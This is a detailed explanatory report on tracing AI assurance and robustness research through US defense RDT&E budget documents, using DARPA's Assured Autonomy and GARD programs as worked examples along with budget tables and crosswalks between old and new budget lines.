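# Finding AI assurance and testing research in the US defense research budget

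## How the Pentagon's research budget is organized and documented

The US Department of Defense pays for developing and testing military technology through the research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) part of its budget. The department accounted for half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year (FY) 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, so its newest budget documents carry that name.

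The Pentagon's research budget funds aircraft, missiles, satellites, laboratory science and some artificial intelligence. A smaller part of the AI work studies whether AI systems keep working in bad conditions, how to test them, and what evidence would justify putting one in a weapon or a command post. This research is hard to find in the budget because the department sorts its research money by the organization that spends it and the technology's stage of development, not by subject. Neither AI nor research on its reliability has its own code.

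Keyword searches do not help much in finding AI assurance research. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) is the master list of research lines for FY2027. In it, "assured" appears in the titles of lines for navigation signals and microelectronics, and "robust" appears in the title of a Cyber Command line for network infrastructure. A search for "assurance" leads, among other places, to an office that reviews wind farms and other energy projects for conflicts with military flying. To find AI assurance research, a reader has to learn how the budget is organized and then read the descriptions beneath the titles.

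### Accounts and stages

Congress provides RDT&E money in accounts, nearly all of which correspond to an organization. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force have one each, and the Navy's also covers the Marine Corps. The Defense-Wide account funds agencies outside the services, such as the Missile Defense Agency, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research through programs of limited duration. A very small account belongs to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons and reports to Congress. The FY2027 R-1 also lists a fund for Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program. Defense-Wide is the largest account, with an FY2027 request of $156.2 billion compared with $74.2 billion for the Air Force, and it contains most of the budget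 lines that include AI assurance work.

Each account consists of program elements (PEs), the numbered budget lines the department uses to request and track research money. The department groups these lines into eight budget activities, which run roughly from basic research to systems in use.

| Code | Budget activity | What it pays for | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamental phenomena, with no product in mind | $2.1 billion |
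| 6.2 | Applied research | Study of ways to meet a recognized military need, short of developing a system | $6.1 billion |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and subsystems, and their trial in field experiments or simulation | $17.4 billion |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Evaluation of prototypes in realistic operating conditions | $103.8 billion |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering of a system to meet set requirements before full production, including its first operational tests | $48.3 billion |
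| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratory upkeep, test aircraft and ships, studies | $13.6 billion |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in the field or close to full production | $132.8 billion |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Software, from development and testing through purchase and operation | $2.0 billion |

The amounts come from the Department of War's R-1 and leave out $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, which has its own activity codes. The descriptions summarize the department's financial regulation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022) reproduces at length. The regulation had no entry for 6.8 at the time, so that description comes from the White House budget office.

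Activities 6.1 to 6.3 together make up science and technology (S&T), the part of the budget that most resembles research in the ordinary sense. The FY2027 request for S&T is $25.7 billion, about 7.5 percent of the research budget request and less than the $27.8 billion the department shows for FY2026. The rest of the research budget is closer to engineering, and much of it goes to improving equipment that soldiers already use.

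### Assurance, testing and robustness

These terms matter because people use them loosely and because work under each heading can fall under a different budget activity. For example, a small drone might carry an image classifier, a program that sorts vehicles in camera pictures into tanks, military trucks and civilian cars.

Robustness is the classifier's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, degraded or deliberately manipulated. Snow on the vehicles might be unusual if all the training pictures came from a desert. A scratched lens degrades the picture. An opponent can manipulate the input by painting a pattern on a truck's roof so that the classifier labels it a car.

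Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring a system's performance and judging the results against requirements. To test a drone that labels vehicles, for example, a team flies it over a range where they know the position of every vehicle. They count the wrong labels and compare the error rate with a requirement, such as no more than two errors in a hundred when flying below 300 meters in daylight.

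AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system will behave as required under stated conditions. That evidence includes the flight tests. It might also include a mathematical bound on how far a small change in a picture can alter the label, or a software monitor that alerts the operator when a picture is unlike anything in the training data, together with proof that the monitor works.

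A classifier that passes its daylight test can still fail in fog. Even if it is robust, a commander can't tell whether to rely on it without evidence.

Suppose the Pentagon pays for all of this. University research on defending against painted patterns would probably count as applied research, 6.2. A tool that generates thousands of artificial fog pictures for testers could be funded under 6.3, or under 6.6 along with the test ranges. Tests of the finished drone belong in 6.5, usually inside the drone's own program element, where a single line covers both testing and the airframe. If the Army retrains the classifier after the drone enters service, the new tests probably fall under 6.7. Assurance work on one classifier is then spread across four or five budget activities, and the word "assurance" may not appear in any of the titles.

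### Reading a program element number

Program element numbers look like serial numbers, but they have parts. The number 0603941D8Z, which belongs to a line for test technology, breaks down as follows:

- 06 is the force program, one of the broad categories into which the department divides its plans. Program 6 is research and development. Others include strategic forces (01), general purpose forces (02) and space (12).
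- 03 is the nominal budget activity, here advanced technology development. The shorthand "6.3" comes from the two parts together: program 6, activity 3.
- 941 is a serial number.
- D8Z is the suffix for the organization, here the Office of the Secretary of Defense. DARPA's lines end in E, the Army's in A, the Missile Defense Agency's in C.

The suffix doesn't always identify which office a line belongs to. The Pentagon's central office for data and AI, its main developer of test ranges and its new group for autonomous weapons all have lines ending in D8Z because they all fall under the Secretary's office.

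The activity digits can be misleading. The number 0604122D8Z belongs to a command-and-control line of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its digits indicate activity 4, but the FY2027 R-1 lists it under activities 5 and 6 instead. The activity 5 entry has $141.6 million in FY2025 actuals and nothing for later years, while the activity 6 entry has $271.6 million for FY2025. Someone who found only the activity 6 entry would miss about a third of the line's FY2025 money.

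The same mismatch appears in the first 19 lines under activity 4 in the Defense-Wide account, which all have 03 in the activity position and include several of the big missile defense programs. A science and technology total that counted every program whose number starts with 0603 would therefore include the interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles. Outside force program 6, the third and fourth digits do not stand for a budget activity.

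The R-1 has a separate column, "Act", for the activity under which the department actually requests the money. That column is reliable except in the Golden Dome fund, where codes 01, 02 and 03 stand instead for operation and maintenance, procurement, and research. About $3.3 billion of the R-1's FY2027 RDT&E total is therefore for operating or buying things.

Program element numbers also change. DARPA replaced most of its program elements between FY2025 and FY2026, so a number from an old document may not appear in a new one.

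### From the R-1 to the contract

The Department of Defense sets the format of its budget exhibits in its financial management regulation, in a chapter last updated in September 2022. Four of these exhibits are useful for tracing research, and people normally read them in order.

The first document, the R-1, lists 0603941D8Z as line 76 of the Defense-Wide account in its FY2027 edition. The row has a number, a title ("Test & Evaluation Science & Technology"), an activity code and amounts for three fiscal years, including a request of $3.8 billion for FY2027. It doesn't describe what the money buys or separate the testing of AI from the testing of, say, hypersonic missiles.

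The next document to consult is the justification book, in which an agency explains its request. DARPA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense each publish their own. Each program element in the book opens with an R-2 exhibit, which states the element's purpose and includes a table dividing its funding among projects. The exhibit also includes a comparison with the previous year's budget, which shows what Congress added or cut and what the department moved elsewhere. The R-2 stops at the project level, and a project can be very broad.

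An R-2A follows for each project, and this is where most of the searching happens. It describes named efforts, such as a single DARPA program, and gives the amount for each in the last completed year, the current year and the year of the request. It is the place to look for anything the department has published about hardening a classifier against manipulated images. Its weakness is that each amount covers the whole effort. If a $20 million effort builds a targeting aid and also measures how well the aid copes with camouflage, the R-2A usually gives only the total.

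The R-3, or project cost analysis, lists the companies, laboratories and government offices that do the work, with the type of contract, award dates and yearly costs. It groups these under headings such as product development and, separately, test and evaluation. But the exhibit contains almost no technical detail, and agencies generally prepare it only for lines beyond the science and technology stage. For 6.1 to 6.3, which include much of the research on AI robustness, a reader usually has to find the contractors some other way, such as through contract announcements.

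Two other gaps affect every search. Each book covers only three fiscal years in detail, so a program that ended in FY2022 no longer appears in the FY2027 book, and its history is in older ones. Also, $58.7 billion of the FY2027 request, about 17 percent, is for classified programs. The R-1 lists these in rows numbered 999999999, with an amount but no public description. Some of that money may well pay for testing AI, but outsiders can't tell how much.

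### Requests, enacted amounts and actuals

A program can have three different amounts for the same year. The request is what the president asks Congress for, the enacted amount is what Congress provides in law, and the actual is the amount on the budget line after the year has ended and the department has finished moving money around. A single R-1 shows the three amounts for different years. The FY2027 edition, for example, gives the FY2027 request, the FY2026 enacted amount and the FY2025 actual. Following one year's money from request to actual therefore requires three successive editions.

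The R-1 counts total obligational authority, roughly the value of the commitments that the department may enter into, so even its "actual" figures do not measure cash paid out.

The enacted and actual amounts for a single line can differ widely even if no one decided to cut it. For example, the law requires agencies with large research budgets to set aside a share for small firms, and the department collects that share from other lines after Congress has acted. DARPA's small business line therefore shows $130.1 million in the FY2025 actuals but is blank for FY2026 and FY2027. The difference is modest for RDT&E as a whole. The Congressional Research Service puts the main RDT&E title of the FY2025 defense appropriations at $141.2 billion, and the corresponding FY2025 actual in the newer R-1 is $143.3 billion.

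Funding is also either discretionary, meaning it comes from yearly appropriations acts, or mandatory, meaning it comes from other laws. The difference mattered little for defense research until 2025, when Congress used a reconciliation act, a budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, to give the military about $150 billion of mandatory money on top of its regular budget.

This mandatory money is harder to trace than regular appropriations, which come with committee tables that tie the money to program elements. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) points out that the 2025 law provided money for broad purposes and particular weapons without a committee report containing such tables. The R-1 therefore has a separate FY2026 column for this money, headed "Spend Plan", and its line-by-line amounts are the department's own allocation. The department's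 FY2026 budget request assigned about $37 billion of the reconciliation money to RDT&E, but the spend plan in the April 2026 R-1 assigns $65.5 billion. If an assurance program's funding jumps in FY2026, the cause may be a one-time law rather than a lasting increase.

### The FY2027 request and what Congress has done with it

For FY2027 the administration requested $343.7 billion for RDT&E, including $218.8 billion in discretionary and $124.9 billion in mandatory funding. The FY2026 total was $210.4 billion, with $144.9 billion from regular appropriations and $65.5 billion from the reconciliation law. If Congress granted the full request, the research budget would grow by 63 percent.

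Two Defense-Wide lines, one for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and one for the industrial base, account for $94.2 billion, or three quarters, of the mandatory part. Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, told reporters in April 2026 that the department wanted mandatory money for one-time increases and for "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds."

The two parts need different laws. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the discretionary request goes through the appropriations committees and needs some Democratic votes in the Senate, while the mandatory request goes through the budget and armed services committees as a party-line reconciliation bill. Appropriators from the president's own party have disliked this arrangement. The House Appropriations Committee, which reported its defense spending bill on June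 26, 2026, called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to*. On July 22, the House passed its version of the yearly defense policy act, which authorizes programs but does not fund them.

Congress did not finish its twelve yearly spending bills before the fiscal year began on October 1. President Trump signed a stopgap on September 2 that runs through December 11, and none of the bills had become law by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The stopgap keeps funding largely at FY2026 levels, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

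On November 16 the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own defense bill, which would shift nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular appropriations. The committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $203 billion for research, development and testing. That is less than the $218.8 billion discretionary request, even though the bill includes some of the mandatory items, but the comparison is rough because the summary does not specify which accounts it counts. The Army would get $19.4 billion, slightly more than its discretionary request. The Navy would get $29.9 billion against a request of $32.4 billion, and the Air Force $67.4 billion against $73.1 billion. The committee's bill text, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is marked as a draft for the committee and its staff in preparation for markup, the session at which members amend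 a bill.

After the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Republicans have only weeks left to pass a reconciliation bill for the mandatory request. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on December 3 toward a package that would join another stopgap to the defense policy act, while the full-year defense total remained unsettled. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the next stopgap could run into February or March. Until a full-year law passes, every FY2027 amount for an assurance program is a request, and the latest amounts backed by a regular appropriation are those for FY2026.

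## Two finished DARPA programs: Assured Autonomy and GARD

Two completed DARPA programs fit the definition of AI assurance closely enough to illustrate how to search the budget documents. Assured Autonomy looked for ways to keep the safety evidence for a machine up to date while the machine is in use. It focused on machines with some parts that learn from data. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) looked for defenses against manipulated inputs, such as a painted pattern that makes a truck look like a car. DARPA announced both programs by name. Assured Autonomy is fairly easy to find in the budget once a reader knows where to look, but GARD is much harder.

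### Assured Autonomy

Engineers often argue that a machine is safe by writing an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports narrow claims that together support a broad one. For a robotic truck, the broad claim might be that it always stops before hitting an obstacle. One narrow claim could be that the brakes stop the truck within 40 meters, and another that the camera software recognizes an obstacle at 60 meters. Physics and brake tests support the brake claim. The camera claim is harder to support if the software is a neural network that learned from examples, because its test results may hold only for scenes like those in the tests.

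In slides for prospective bidders, DARPA described the conventional method as applicable only to "non-learning systems operating in well-characterized environments." DARPA added that learning from data makes the design more uncertain and leads to unpredictable behavior in operation. Sandeep Neema, the program's manager, gave another reason in an announcement carried by I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. He said existing safety standards mainly addressed systems with a human in the loop and did not extend to highly autonomous systems that learn.

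DARPA's proposed solution was "continual assurance", which DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) defines in two steps. Developers first establish provisionally, at design time, that the system is safe and works correctly. They then monitor, update and evaluate that judgment during operation, as the system and its surroundings change. In the truck example, a monitor would compare the camera's images with those used in testing. If snow starts to fall and the images no longer match, the tests no longer support the claim about recognizing obstacles at 60 meters. The truck could then slow down until a shorter distance is enough.

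According to its budget exhibits, DARPA planned to develop three things in FY2018: software to represent assurance cases formally and re-evaluate them during operation, tools to prove properties of systems with learned parts, and learning methods that respect safety limits. For FY2019 it added tools to generate assurance cases automatically from a system's design description. The FY2020 plans included monitors to detect when the operating environment drifts away from the training environment, and methods for applying formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a stated property) to larger systems.

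DARPA planned to evaluate the methods on "assurance challenge problems" based on several autonomous platforms. Researchers would apply their methods and assess how reliable they were and how sensitive they were to modeling assumptions. Sensitivity to these assumptions matters because a proof applies to a mathematical model of the truck. If the model has the wrong tire grip for ice, the proof gives little assurance about the real truck.

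HRL Laboratories in Malibu, California, won one of the contracts in May 2018, worth $9.96 million with a potential value of $12.6 million, according to HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contracting data. DARPA received 34 bids. HRL was to build tools that generate "qualified evidence of safety and correctness" for systems with learned parts, which is nearly the definition of AI assurance.

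Most of this describes what DARPA planned to produce, because the printed exhibits list plans for the current and coming years and leave out results. The data file attached to each exhibit contains more. The FY2020 file, for example, lists what DARPA's radio spectrum competition finished in FY2018, which the printed pages omit, so the data files are also worth checking for what Assured Autonomy accomplished in a given year.

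### GARD

DARPA opened GARD to proposals on February 12, 2019. By then researchers had shown that changes to an input too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer, and attackers kept defeating new defenses. The solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), singles out adversarial training as a promising defense. This method trains a classifier to stay accurate when someone alters its inputs within a fixed size limit, and it is meant to work against any attack within that limit.

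However, adversarial training is slow, and it protects only against changes that are small by one chosen measure. A classifier trained to withstand a slight change to every pixel may still fail when a sticker changes a few pixels completely. DARPA therefore wanted a theory of why learned systems are vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to compare those defenses. It excluded proposals that dealt only with specific attacks.

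The program covered attackers with different opportunities and levels of knowledge. An attacker might corrupt the training data, which researchers call poisoning, or alter the inputs to a finished system. Altering the inputs could mean changing a digital image or something in the physical world, such as by putting a sticker on a street sign. Some attackers know every internal setting of the model, some can only send it inputs and watch the outputs, and others have no access and must reuse an attack built against a different model. DARPA also required researchers to account for computing time, because a moving vehicle can't use a defense that takes an hour to run.

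GARD was to last 48 months, with a 12-month phase followed by two 18-month phases. Several teams would develop the theory and defenses, and a single team would build the evaluation framework. No organization could do both, so researchers would not evaluate their own work. DARPA planned to test every defense team on still images and on either audio or video. The later phases would add harder inputs, such as infrared images or images with depth information.

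DARPA told the GARD teams to use only published attacks, including any published while the program was running, and put the development of new ones out of scope. A defense that performed well in GARD was therefore good against known attacks. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish how the defense would do against an opponent who has secretly prepared a new attack.

In December 2021, DARPA released a set of evaluation tools to the public. DARPA (2021) credits researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the collection, which has four parts:

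- Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers run a defense against known attacks in set scenarios and can change the scenarios to see whether the results hold.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defenses that Armory uses. It began outside GARD, and the program extended it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene.
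- The Google Research Self-Study repository contains defenses that researchers already know to be broken, so that newcomers can practice finding the faults.

Bruce Draper, then the program's manager, compared the approach to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods so that others can try to break them. DARPA's GARD web page still directs researchers to the tools.

The transfer to CDAO became public in March 2024, when Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event that DARPA had provided "some of those tools and capabilities" to CDAO. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported his remarks. Turek called GARD's defenses state of the art, but the article includes no test results and doesn't specify which tools CDAO received. He described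 CDAO as an office that could adapt the tools for military use and spread them across the department. His remarks don't establish whether anyone has since used the tools to test a military system. CDAO pays for its testing work from its own budget lines, so any further spending on the tools would not appear under GARD.

### Finding Assured Autonomy in the budget

A program announcement may include a name, an office, a manager and a solicitation or contract number, but DARPA's R-2A exhibits use only the name, so a search has to start with the name. The FY2019 justification book is a good place to begin because it contains Assured Autonomy's first two years of funding.

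The program was in 0602303E, "Information & Communications Technology", an applied research element on line 13 of that year's R-1. The title contains nothing about autonomy or safety, so the next step is the R-2, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018). It divides the FY2019 request of $395.3 million among three projects:

- IT-02, "High Productivity, High-Performance Responsive Architectures", with $55.9 million
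- IT-03, "Information Assurance and Survivability", with $259.4 million
- IT-04, "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation", with $80.1 million

Assured Autonomy is in IT-04, alongside a program for translating languages that have few available linguists. The only hint of it in the project's description is a passing mention of unmanned systems that operate safely "with high degrees of autonomy". Someone looking for assurance would naturally open IT-03 instead, but that project is about cybersecurity. Its programs protect the electric grid, trace hackers and defend networks from floods of traffic.

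In the R-2A for IT-04, the title and amounts for Assured Autonomy are at the bottom of page 26 of 29 and the description starts on page 27, so a keyword search can lead to the description without showing the amounts. DARPA introduced the program as "an outgrowth from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence program" with the aim of "continual assurance of learning-enabled autonomous systems to guarantee safety properties in uncertain environments." It justified the work by noting that existing test methods apply only to systems that do not learn, so systems that do learn "lack rigorous safety assurance".

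Adding up a project's named programs can show whether any money is left for an unnamed assurance effort. In IT-04, the five programs with FY2019 money add up to the project's full request of $80.073 million, so none is left, although part of another program's money could still go to similar work.

For Assured Autonomy, the book shows a dash for FY2017, $14.7 million for FY2018 and a request of $18.0 million for FY2019. The FY2018 amount is DARPA's plan under the president's request, not an enacted or actual amount. DARPA published the book in February 2018, before Congress had passed that year's appropriations, and the FY2018 total for the whole line matches the president's earlier request.

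The next book, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), covers the same line for FY2020 and corrects the program's FY2018 figure to an actual $15.7 million. The program gained $1 million even though the whole line lost $13.2 million to the small business set-aside. For FY2019, the amount after Congress acted is $17.5 million, half a million below the request, and the FY2020 request is $25.6 million.

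Congress also added $25 million to IT-04 for FY2019 under the heading "DARPA Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence". DARPA planned to use it for software that recognizes sequences of events and for applying AI to chemistry data. The project total is a poor guide to spending on assurance, because IT-04 grew well beyond its request in the same year that Assured Autonomy received slightly less than DARPA had asked for.

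DARPA's written explanations for the increases do not help much either. It gave nearly the same reason for FY2019 and FY2020, that development was accelerating and researchers were testing the technology on several platforms.

### Finding GARD in the budget

DARPA published its FY2020 budget book in March 2019, a month after the GARD solicitation, so that book is the natural place to look first. GARD does not appear in projects IT-02 or IT-04 of 0602303E. The named programs in each project account for its entire FY2020 request, so neither has a separate GARD entry.

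The most likely remaining places for GARD's funding are IT-03, which DARPA had renamed "Cyber Security", and 0601101E, DARPA's basic research line. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for 0601101E includes a project called "Math and Computer Sciences", with an FY2020 request of $220.8 million. The project supports work on machine learning and the theory of computation, which would suit GARD's theoretical goals, but GARD's budget line remains unconfirmed.

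Readers could confuse GARD with "Adversarial AI for RF", a separate program with a similar aim. The FY2019 exhibit for 0602303E includes a $9 million request for this new effort to protect military AI from spoofing, with a focus on radio systems and electronic warfare. The program no longer appears under its project in the FY2020 book. DARPA's notes in that project record another program's move to a new line, but not what happened to this one.

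The clearest budget evidence for GARD is a DefenseScoop article from the end of the program, which reports a request of $10 million for FY2024 and nothing for FY2025 because the work was ending. It quotes the justification book, in which DARPA wrote that existing defenses "have proven brittle" because of a focus on individual attacks and "weak methods for testing and evaluation". The article does not name the program element.

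GARD's share can still be estimated. The FY2024 edition of HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists that year's request for 0602303E as $333.0 million, and HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists the request for 0601101E as $311.5 million. GARD's $10 million would be about 3 percent of either request.

### The amounts by year

The table combines the two searches. The Assured Autonomy amounts and the line totals through the FY2020 request come from DARPA's exhibits. The FY2019 actual and most of the later totals come from the FY2026 edition of HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*. Readers still have to trace the amounts marked "Missing", in most cases through DARPA's books for FY2021 and later.

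| Fiscal year and status | Whole line, 0602303E | Assured Autonomy | Share of line | GARD (line unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 request | $392.8 million | $14.7 million | 3.7% | Not begun |
| 2018 actual | $379.6 million | $15.7 million | 4.1% | Not begun |
| 2019 request | $395.3 million | $18.0 million | 4.6% | Not begun |
| 2019 enacted | $405.0 million | $17.5 million | 4.3% | Missing |
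| 2019 actual | $401.5 million | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2020 request | $442.6 million | $25.6 million | 5.8% | Missing |
| 2020 actual | $416.9 million | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2021 actual | $405.8 million | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2022 actual | $463.8 million | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2023 actual | $365.0 million | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2024 request | $333.0 million | Missing | Missing | $10.0 million |
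| 2024 actual | $317.9 million | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 2025 request | Missing | Missing | Missing | None |

A year with no amount in the table may or may not have had funding. HRL's contract for Assured Autonomy ran for six years and four months, until about September 2024, so work continued well beyond the last amount in the table. But DARPA could have committed the money earlier, so we can't tell from the contract's dates which years had funding. Budget line 0602303E can be traced only to FY2026, when DARPA requested nothing for it and moved its continuing efforts to new lines.

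The most reliable total for Assured Autonomy is $33.2 million, the sum of the actual amount for FY2018 and the enacted amount for FY2019. In each year with data, the program received 4 to 6 percent of a budget line that mostly paid for cybersecurity and other computing research.

Those shares also depend on what counts as assurance. IT-04 included Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a program to make learned systems give reasons for their conclusions, with a FY2019 request of $22 million. It could count as assurance because DARPA presented the explanations as a way for military users to decide whether to trust a system, but a system can give a clear explanation and still be wrong. Counting Explainable AI and the radio program along with Assured Autonomy would raise the FY2019 request for assurance from $18.0 million to $49.0 million, or from 4.6 to 12.4 percent of the line.

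### Which keywords work

The two programs have similar purposes but are described in different terms. The table shows how eight search terms match Assured Autonomy's entry in the FY2019 exhibit, and how they match GARD's full name and the passage DefenseScoop quoted. The last column gives examples of what else each term finds in the FY2019 exhibit.

| Search term | Assured Autonomy | GARD | Other matches |
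|---|---|---|---|
| assurance | Found | Missed | The cybersecurity project IT-03 |
| safety | Found | Missed | Design tools for resisting cyberattacks |
| robust | Missed | Found, in the name | Power grid monitoring, radio systems |
| adversarial | Missed | Found | AI for radio, detection of misinformation |
| artificial intelligence | Found once | Missed | Explainable AI, chip design |
| machine learning | Found | Missed | Radio, chip and cybersecurity programs |
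| test and evaluation | Missed | Missed | Detection of network intruders |
| autonomous | Found | Found | Software agents that disable botnets |

Some of the misses come from small differences in wording. DARPA wrote "test, evaluation, verification and validation" for Assured Autonomy and "testing and evaluation" for GARD, so a search for the standard phrase finds neither. The GARD passage uses the abbreviations "ML" and "AI", so searching for the spelled-out terms misses it. "Autonomous" finds both, but it finds GARD only because the passage mentions that attackers could take control of autonomous systems. An entry about protecting an image classifier might not contain the word.

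Searching for technical terms gives more precise results if the reader already knows them. In the FY2019 exhibit, "learning-enabled" appears only in the Assured Autonomy entry. Broad words find more, and some of the extra matches are worth checking. For example, the botnet program, a cybersecurity tool with a $21 million FY2019 request, planned to use AI techniques to make its software agents "safe and reliable". That is arguably assurance work, but the exhibit does not give a separate amount for it.

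A search that works in one year's budget book can fail in the next. For FY2020, DARPA renamed IT-04 "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis" and removed the mention of Explainable Artificial Intelligence from the Assured Autonomy entry, so the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in the project's title but no longer in the entry. DARPA also dropped the word "assurance" from IT-03's title, where it had been a false lead. The project codes stayed the same in both books, so they are better than titles for following a program from year to year.

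## DARPA's renumbered budget lines and its current assurance programs

In FY2026, DARPA moved all of its science and technology work into new program elements and gave the projects inside them new codes. To follow AI assurance work past FY2025, a reader has to match the old budget lines to the new ones before looking for DARPA's current programs.

### Thirteen old lines and eight new ones

The FY2027 R-1 lists both DARPA's old and new budget lines. The old line that paid for Assured Autonomy, 0602303E, has $353.0 million in FY2025 actuals and nothing for FY2026 or FY2027. A new line, 0602025E, "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", has nothing for FY2025 and $1,318.4 million enacted for FY2026. Eight new science and technology lines replaced thirteen old ones. Only DARPA's two management and support lines kept their numbers.

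Because DARPA renumbered its budget lines, charts of a single line can be misleading. HigherGov's *Tactical Technology* shows a FY2026 request of $0.0 million for the old applied research line, 0602702E. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* shows zero for the new basic research line, 0601122E, from FY2014 to FY2025, then a request of $360.5 million for FY2026. Someone who saw only these charts might wrongly conclude that DARPA stopped funding battlefield technology and began funding basic research in 2026.

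The break almost disappears when the lines are added up by budget activity. The amounts below come from the Department of War's R-1.

| Budget activity | FY2025 actual (old lines) | FY2026 enacted (new lines) | FY2026 reconciliation money (spend plan) | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | $366.2 million | $345.1 million | $12.5 million | $387.6 million |
| 6.2 Applied research | $1,519.8 million | $1,738.1 million | $344.5 million | $2,098.8 million |
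| 6.3 Advanced technology development | $2,254.3 million | $2,109.0 million | $110.0 million | $2,439.5 million |
| Total | $4,140.3 million | $4,192.2 million | $467.0 million | $4,925.9 million |

Regular funding for DARPA's science and technology work was 1.3 percent higher in FY2026 than in FY2025, but the FY2025 actuals leave out $130.1 million that DARPA had already moved to its small business line. With that money added back, FY2026 funding was about 2 percent lower. In either case, the renumbering mostly rearranged existing money.

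DARPA's website lists an enacted FY2026 budget of $4.322 billion and an FY2027 request of $5.039 billion, an increase of 17 percent. The enacted figure leaves out the $467 million of reconciliation money, and including it cuts the increase to 5 percent. Neither figure includes DARPA's share of the Golden Dome fund, which is $697.7 million in the FY2026 spend plan and $174.3 million in the FY2027 request. That share has its own budget line number, 0603159D8Z, so a search for lines ending in E misses it.

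### Matching the old lines to the new

DARPA's FY2026 R-2 exhibits are the best source for matching its old budget lines to the new ones. Two outside publishers describe the exhibits in enough detail to establish some of the matches, but others are inferred from titles and amounts.

The clearest match is for 0603766E, "Network-Centric Warfare Technology". Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), which cites DARPA's FY2026 book, traces the old line's work to two projects in the new line 0603467E. DAT-01 had a FY2026 request of $445.3 million and DAT-06 had one of $974.0 million. Together they make up 82 percent of the new line's $1,733.5 million request, as listed in HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. DAT-06 has the same title as the line that contains it, so their amounts are easy to confuse. The two projects combined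 are much larger than the old line, which had $839.0 million in FY2025, so they probably absorbed work from other lines too.

The basic research match is nearly as firm. HigherGov describes 0601122E as a consolidation of DARPA's earlier basic research lines, and the R-1 lists FY2025 funding for only two of them. The largest project in the new line, "Math and Computer Sciences", also has the same title as a project in the old line 0601101E.

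Project titles are the best link between the old budget lines and the new ones, although they were a poor guide to the old lines' contents. They are also the main evidence for where 0602303E went. HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* describes 0602025E as a combination of work from several earlier lines but doesn't give their numbers. One of the projects in 0602025E is "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis", DARPA's FY2020 title for Assured Autonomy's project. Another is "Cyber Security", the FY2020 title of a neighboring project in the same old line.

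Some old budget lines can be only partly matched to new ones. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes the new line 0603469E as combining advanced electronics, command and control, and cyber work. The old electronics and command and control lines together had $739.4 million in FY2025, but the FY2026 request for the new line was $345.6 million. More than half of the old money must have gone elsewhere or ended.

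The crosswalk below also draws on HigherGov's *Warfighting Performance*, which covers the new line for biologically based materials and medical technology.

| Old line | FY2025 actual | New line from FY2026 | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0601101E Defense Research Sciences | $280.0 million | 0601122E Emerging Opportunities | Documented consolidation of basic research |
| 0601117E Basic Operational Medical Research Science | $86.3 million | 0601122E Emerging Opportunities | Documented consolidation of basic research |
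| 0602303E Information & Communications Technology | $353.0 million | 0602025E Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics | Inferred from two project titles |
| 0602716E Electronics Technology | $621.1 million | 0602025E Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics | Inferred from a project title |
| 0602715E Materials and Biological Technology | $304.7 million | Probably split between 0602025E and 0602024E Warfighting Performance | Inferred from descriptions |
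| 0602115E Biomedical Technology | $128.3 million | 0602024E Warfighting Performance | Inferred from the description |
| 0602702E Tactical Technology | $112.7 million | Possibly 0602023E Access and Awareness and 0602026E Effects | Inferred by elimination |
| 0603766E Network-Centric Warfare Technology | $839.0 million | 0603467E DARPA Advanced Technology Development | Documented |
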